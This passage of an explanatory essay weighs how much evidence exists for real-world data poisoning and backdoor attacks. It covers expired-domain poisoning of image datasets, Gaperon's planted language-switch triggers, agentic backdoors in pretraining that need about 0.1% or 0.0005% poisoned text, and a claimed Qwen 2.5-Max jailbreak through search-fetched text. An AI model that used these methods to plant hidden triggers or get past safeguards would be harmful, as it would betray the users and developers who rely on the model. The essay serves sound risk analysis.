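Carlini and colleagues searched for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack. In CC-3M, they found one domain that had changed hands and served different pictures, but its new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 4.2 million domains hosted at least one changed picture. The researchers examined a few thousand of these and saw nothing malicious, but if 100 of the domains had been malicious, a random sample of 3,000 would have had only about a 7% chance of including one. The search covered two of the ten collections and ended in 2022.

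Reese and colleagues report that running TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories had not found a coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is the broadest check anyone has described, but it is much weaker for large models than for small ones. Reese and colleagues also report that methods that inspect weights become much less effective as models grow, and that traditional detection is computationally infeasible for large language models.

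Some claims of real attacks are exaggerated. AISLE, a security company, says in its blog post *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that models with hidden triggers have already appeared "in the wild". Its example is PoisonGPT, a tampered model that researchers uploaded to a public hub under a name resembling that of a genuine one. Reese and colleagues class this as a demonstration.

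Criminals use model hubs mostly to spread ordinary malware. Reese and colleagues describe uploaded models that carry malicious code but did not rely on hidden triggers. *Data poisoning*, a page by the security vendor Vectra AI, reports that in May 2026 researchers found malware in the repository then at the top of Hugging Face's trending list. These cases confirm that many people will download a dangerous file from a hub. They provide little evidence about backdoors, because a backdoored model need not contain any malicious code for a scanner to find.

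The best-documented attempt to influence models through web text involves no trigger. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, a trade press article, cites a study published by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. The study describes a coordinated attempt to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council later found popular chatbots citing the network's sites. But a chatbot that searches the web can cite a page it never trained on, so the citations don't show that the propaganda reached the training data.

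The same confusion surrounds a case involving Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from Alibaba. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, a hacker known as Pliny claimed to have bypassed the model's restrictions the day after its release, using text he had posted online months earlier. Some observers called this poisoning of the training data. Pliny said the model's search tool fetched the text while it was answering, which would work even on a model trained on clean data. The evidence is his word and that of commenters who claimed to have done the same with other models.

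Reese and colleagues list two further incidents. Spammers have adapted their messages to weaken Gmail's filter over time, which is availability poisoning if the filter learns from those messages. An intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code. That allegation comes from a Chinese news outlet that Reuters quoted, and few details are known.

*Gaperon* (2025) describes the one well-confirmed example of triggers in the pretraining data of a full-scale language model. The developers mixed harmless trigger sequences into the training text of a family of French and English models to give other researchers something to study. The triggers, which make a model switch language, worked at a high rate after training, although the model was trained on the poisoned text only once among trillions of tokens. This extends Souly and colleagues' result to a much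 larger body of text, but the developers controlled the data, and an outsider would have had to get the same text past their filters.

None of these cases involves an object in front of a camera. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and no confirmed physical attack has become public since. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026), a news article on the TrojAI report, describes the report's subject as hypothetical.

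### How much the silence proves

Suppose burglars have used the painted triangle n times, and each break-in has a 2% chance of leading to a public report that identifies the trigger. The chance that there has been no such report is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% for 10 break-ins, 36% for 50, and 5% for 150. On these invented numbers, the lack of reports is good evidence against hundreds of attacks but almost no evidence against ten.

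The real chance of a report could well be lower than 2%. The company would have to notice the missed break-in among all the others its model misses, and suspect the triangle instead of poor light. It would need the original training photographs to show that someone had tampered with them, and it would have to be willing to tell its customers. If nobody has used the backdoor yet, there is no missed break-in to investigate. Malware has to run on the victim's computer, where security software scans for it. We may hear about malware in model files and not about backdoors partly because malware is easier to find.

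Finding a trigger would not prove an attack either. Reese and colleagues describe "natural Trojans", weaknesses that a model learns from patterns in its training data without anyone planting them, such as treating a grassy background as a sign of a cow. If the door company found that its model missed burglars beside a certain brand of doormat, it would have to check the training data to learn whether somebody had planted the weakness.

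Companies may not keep full records of what goes into training their models. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, offers an informed guess, not a survey finding, that leading AI companies audit their finished models but don't keep a tamper-proof record of all training inputs or reliably prevent someone from swapping a deployed model for another. Vectra AI found no figure for how often poisoning happens in any of the analyst reports and surveys it consulted.

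### Is a backdoor worth the trouble?

In the slides for his talk *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) notes that some 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning had produced "almost no 'real' attacks". He thinks this is because researchers tend to study how much damage an attack could do and neglect whether anybody could carry it out.

A sceptic would say that attackers have easier options. A burglar can wear a hood or cover the lens. To fool the model itself, the burglar can buy the same camera and use it to work out an adversarial pattern, or find a natural Trojan, which would work just as well. To use a backdoor, the burglar has to plan months ahead, guess which data the company will use, and hope that the tampered pictures survive cleaning. The burglar also can't be sure that the trigger will work, because success rates varied so much between networks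 in Truong and colleagues' experiments. Even an insider may have a simpler route, since Forethought thinks that replacing a deployed model outright could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack. The attackers in the confirmed incidents used malware, spam and propaganda, which fits this view.

An attacker looking for adversarial inputs needs the finished model, or something close to it, to practise on, but an attacker planting a backdoor does not. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assumed an attacker who could add documents to the pretraining text but knew nothing about the model, its later training or its deployment. Their largest model, which could run commands on a computer, still obeyed the attacker at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts containing an ordinary-looking trigger, and tests on clean inputs did not reveal this.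 The trigger was text that would occur naturally on the victim's machine, so the attacker did not have to supply it.

That success rate required poisoning 0.1% of the training text, or about 100 million tokens. This is far more than the 250 documents that made Souly and colleagues' models write gibberish, and an outsider would struggle to publish that much unnoticed. But Hu and colleagues also got the attack to work some of the time with 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which one person could easily publish.

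The strength of the sceptics' case therefore depends on the target. A backdoor makes little sense against a single house with a camera that anyone can buy and test. An attacker cannot buy an army's system for telling soldiers from civilians and try patterns on it at home, but its builders may have trained it on pictures from a public list of web addresses. Some of those addresses are for sale, so an attacker could buy them and replace the pictures.
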